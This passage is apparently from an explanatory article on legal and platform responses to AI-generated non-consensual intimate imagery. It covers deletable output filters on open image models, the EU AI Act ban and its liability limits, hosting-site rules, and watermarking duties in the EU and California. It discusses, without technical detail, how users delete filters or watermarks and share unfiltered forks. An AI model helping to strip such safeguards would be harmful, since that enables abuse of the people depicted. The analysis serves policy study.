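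Open-source projects can't adopt a filter requirement and remain open source, since their users must be free to change any part of the program.

### Why hosting sites matter

GitHub, Hugging Face and CivitAI all restrict material connected with non-consensual intimate imagery, in different ways. The rule GitHub proposed in 2024 depends on what a project encourages or promotes, so an unfiltered fork that mentions only film-making could stay, but an identical fork that advertises fake nudes could not. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without the explicit consent of the person shown. Since May 2025, CivitAI has banned models designed to recreate real people, whatever the uploader's purpose. Moderators can apply that rule by looking at the model, but it also excludes models for harmless portraits.

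None of these rules forbids removing a filter as such. They can still reduce misuse by making unfiltered copies harder to find.

In an invented example, 1,000 people want to misuse a program and its filter catches 900 of them. Those who know where to find an unfiltered copy can get it in five minutes, and none of them give up. The others need two hours to get round the filter, and 70% of them give up. If a popular site hosts the copy and 90% of the 900 know about it, only 63 give up and 937 people still misuse the program. If the site takes the copy down, the filter is just as easy to delete, but only 30% of the 900 can still find a copy quickly, so 441 give up and 559 still misuse the program.

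Hosting sites are also better placed than developers to detect a breach. Anyone can report a file on a public site, and the site can close the uploader's account. This approach is less effective when sites have different rules or enforce them unevenly, as when models that CivitAI had banned were re-uploaded to Hugging Face.

### The European ban

The European Union goes beyond these private rules by making developers legally responsible for their safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does this through a ban that has applied since December 2, 2026. It amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, said he wanted to tackle the technology instead of reprimanding platforms, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

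The new point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable natural person's intimate parts". It also covers realistic material showing such a person in sexually explicit activities. Both kinds of material require the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful work such as criminal investigations and safety testing.

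On their own, these two points could ban almost any capable image generator. Paragraph 1a therefore limits what developers are responsible for. A developer may not put a system on the market or into service if its "intended purpose" is to make the prohibited material. The same applies if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without "significant technical modification", unless the developer has taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions that "reliably prevent" it. These precautions must also correct misuse that people observe or report.

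The ban on use applies only to someone who uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The explanatory recitals include a user who circumvents the safeguards for that purpose, and exclude accidental results. The rules work out as follows:

| Situation | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells an app for undressing people in photographs | Yes |
| A company releases a general image model that readily makes NCII, without adequate safeguards | Yes |
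| A company releases the same model with adequate safeguards | No |
| A business deletes a filter and deliberately makes NCII | Yes |
| A business deletes a filter and makes landscapes | No |

Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority therefore called the measure "not a strict prohibition", according to *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026). The legal definition of intimate material also leaves out some harmful images. The recitals exclude partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity. The ban would probably not cover images of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, even though UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* lists them among the Grok pictures that led to it. It would probably also not cover images altered to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, an example that the researcher Silvia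 Semenzin gave to Soares.

### People who use a model at home

Commentators disagree about whether the ban covers a private person who makes NCII on a home computer. Alexandersson's post for a Swedish digital-rights site, *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026), calls this a direct breach of Article 5. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) points out that Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities from the duties of deployers, the Act's term for users. It concludes that private conduct remains largely a matter for national criminal law.

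William Fry's reading fits the text better, because paragraph 1a bans use only by a "deployer", and the AI Act's definition of that word leaves out personal, non-professional use. Alexandersson himself adds that national law will usually deal with people who run these tools at home.

National laws differ, and an EU directive that will apply from 2027 won't remove all the differences. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) quotes the directive's offence of producing or altering sexual material and "subsequently making [it] accessible to the public". Someone who makes a picture and keeps it private would not commit that offence, although national law may be stricter. Where it isn't, a removable filter could be the only barrier to making the picture.

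### Open-source releases

The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not systems that Article 5 prohibits. A company therefore can't avoid the ban by releasing its model and code for free.

The position of volunteers is less clear. Under the AI Act, making a system available on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that publishes free weights to attract customers would probably meet that definition. A volunteer who publishes a fork as a hobby might not, but the ban also covers putting a system into service, which doesn't have to be commercial.

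A file of weights does nothing without a program to run it, so it is also unclear when the file counts as an AI system. Alexandersson writes that the ban may not cover distributing weights in the same way as it covers a finished system. But he argues that anyone who fine-tunes an open model to undress people, or makes an add-on for that purpose, is the provider of a prohibited system and may not share the files in the EU.

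Seck and Maier explain that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms of any size to remove illegal content once they know about it, though not to monitor everything. A user's report could therefore oblige a hosting site to remove an unfiltered model if the model itself is illegal content, but the site could leave it up if only the pictures made with it are illegal.

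### Whether a deletable filter is adequate

A developer who relies on a filter can find support in Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction. There, the European Parliament and Council list content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards, along with data cleaning, refusal training, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse. They require measures to be reasonable for the specific system and accept those that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. When somebody gets round a safeguard, what the developer must do to correct it depends partly on how they released the system, and the Parliament and Council give "open-source releases" as an example. This suggests that an open model can comply.

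The lawmakers also wrote that the ban should not stop developers from building systems that are technically able to make such images. A developer could argue that a model with a good filter is lawful when the company releases it, and that a user who deletes the filter takes over responsibility.

One argument against relying on a deletable filter is that the article itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. Recitals help courts interpret an article but can't override it. Under Recital 12, developers should also consider "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification". Developers of open image models have known since 2022 that people delete filters, so it would be hard for them to argue that this was unforeseeable.

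The main disagreement is therefore likely to be about what makes a modification "significant". Turning off a documented setting surely isn't significant. Deleting a few lines of code changes little of the program but removes the whole safeguard. A court would probably call that insignificant if it considered the size of the change. It might have disagreed in 2022 if it considered the skill required, since people who couldn't program couldn't do it then, but coding agents have weakened that argument.

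A person who downloads somebody else's unfiltered copy modifies nothing. The original developer could argue that this copy is a different system and that its publisher is responsible for it. That is a reasonable defence against liability for the copy, but it doesn't answer the question about the original release, whose filter the publisher could remove so easily.

Two further requirements in Recital 12 make a filter harder to defend as the only safeguard. First, safeguards must match the state of the art, which now includes cleaning the training data as well as checking the output. The law firm Paul Weiss advises developers of image, video and audio models to prioritise data filtering, input and output classifiers, and content moderation. Second, safeguards must "demonstrably" prevent or sufficiently reduce the prohibited output. A developer can measure how many pictures a filter catches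 while it runs, but nobody has measured how many misusers a removable filter deters.

A deletable filter is therefore probably inadequate as the only safeguard on a model that readily undresses people in images. It is much easier to defend if the developer has also filtered the training data, so that the model can't make NCII even after a user deletes the filter. If the model would need substantial retraining to make NCII, the developer can argue that paragraph 1a doesn't apply, because the output requires significant technical modification. Add-ons complicate this argument, since a user can load one that somebody else has trained. It is unclear from the regulation's text whether loading such a file is a significant modification.

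Terms of use would be an even weaker safeguard on their own. William Fry notes that usage restrictions are just one item on the recital's list, and infers that a developer relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show they were adequate.

Consent requirements are also hard to enforce in software that people run on their own computers. A developer whose system is meant to make intimate pictures of real people must distribute it in a way that lets users reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and advocacy organisation, went further and called for a mandatory consent request whenever a system depicts a real person. A company can keep consent records on its server, but a program on a home computer can only display a request, which the user can answer falsely or remove.

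Alexandersson doubts that tools can determine whether someone has consented, and expects developers to block too much to avoid enormous fines. He also warns that people may turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers in other countries. The law professor Philipp Hacker told Entrevue that the ban will make this content harder to make and use, which he considers worthwhile in itself. This is another disagreement about friction, but the ban adds a legal penalty, which can persuade many companies to add filters at the same time. Evidence from piracy suggests that this is more effective than a filter in one program.

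### Guidance and enforcement so far

The European Commission has not issued final guidance on the ban. It published its general guidelines on prohibited practices in February 2025, before the new points existed. On December 2, 2026, it opened a consultation on draft guidelines for these points, and the consultation runs until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the Commission adopts the guidelines, developers can rely mainly on the recitals.

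No authority has announced a fine under the ban, which is only days old. On the ban's first day, the Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act to request information about undressing apps from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Such a request can lead to an investigation, but it is not a finding that a company broke the law, as tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* explains. People use these four services to find apps, and none of the four is a main site for downloading open models.

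Enforcement has started slowly. UA.News, relaying Politico, reported that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU still accessible on the first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. These sites run on servers, so a regulator can at least identify a service to act against. Enforcement against scattered copies of an open program would be harder.

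The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. A large company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million, and a small one with a turnover of €10 million up to €700,000. These sums may well persuade a company to improve its filter, but they do little to deter an anonymous person who publishes a fork.

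### Duties to mark AI output

The AI Act also requires marks that a user of open software may be able to remove. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. According to William Fry, this duty has applied since August 2, 2026, to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until December 2, 2026, to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

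Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50 of the EU AI Act, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 (Mondaq, *Article 50 EU AI Act*, 2026). The Commission adopted the final version on July 20 (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in June, to show that they comply.

The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Developers who add a watermark in a separate final step have a weak case that it is robust if users can delete that step, and they would have a stronger case if they trained the model to produce watermarked pictures. The "technically feasible" qualifier gives developers of open models some leeway, since no known mark survives every change to the weights.

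Article 50(2) applies to providers, so a private person who turns off the watermark in their own copy doesn't breach it. Somebody who publishes the altered program may become a provider and take on the duty. People who publish deepfakes can have a separate duty to disclose them. Under the draft guidelines, the exemption for personal use doesn't cover published deepfakes that can affect matters of public interest.

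California's AI Transparency Act deals more directly with people who disable marking. The state passed it in 2024 and amended it in October 2025 through Assembly Bill 853, which moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. It covers developers of publicly accessible generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. They must put a hidden disclosure of the developer, the system and the time of creation in the images, video and audio their systems make. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and every day counts as a separate violation.

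A developer who licenses such a system must require licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add the disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Article 50(2) attaches no such consequence to removing a mark. But the developer will seldom learn what an anonymous user has changed at home, and revoking the licence doesn't delete the user's copy. The requirement also fits poorly with open-source licences, which usually don't let the developer end the licence over such a change.

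From January 1, 2027, the 2025 amendment also prohibits hosting sites from knowingly offering for download the code or weights of a generative AI system that doesn't add the required disclosures. A site that never examines its files may be able to say it didn't know, but a specific report from a user would weaken that claim. The rule could make unmarked forks harder to find, which matters more than revoking the licences of people nobody can identify. It wouldn't restrict a fork that keeps the mark and removes only the nudity filter.
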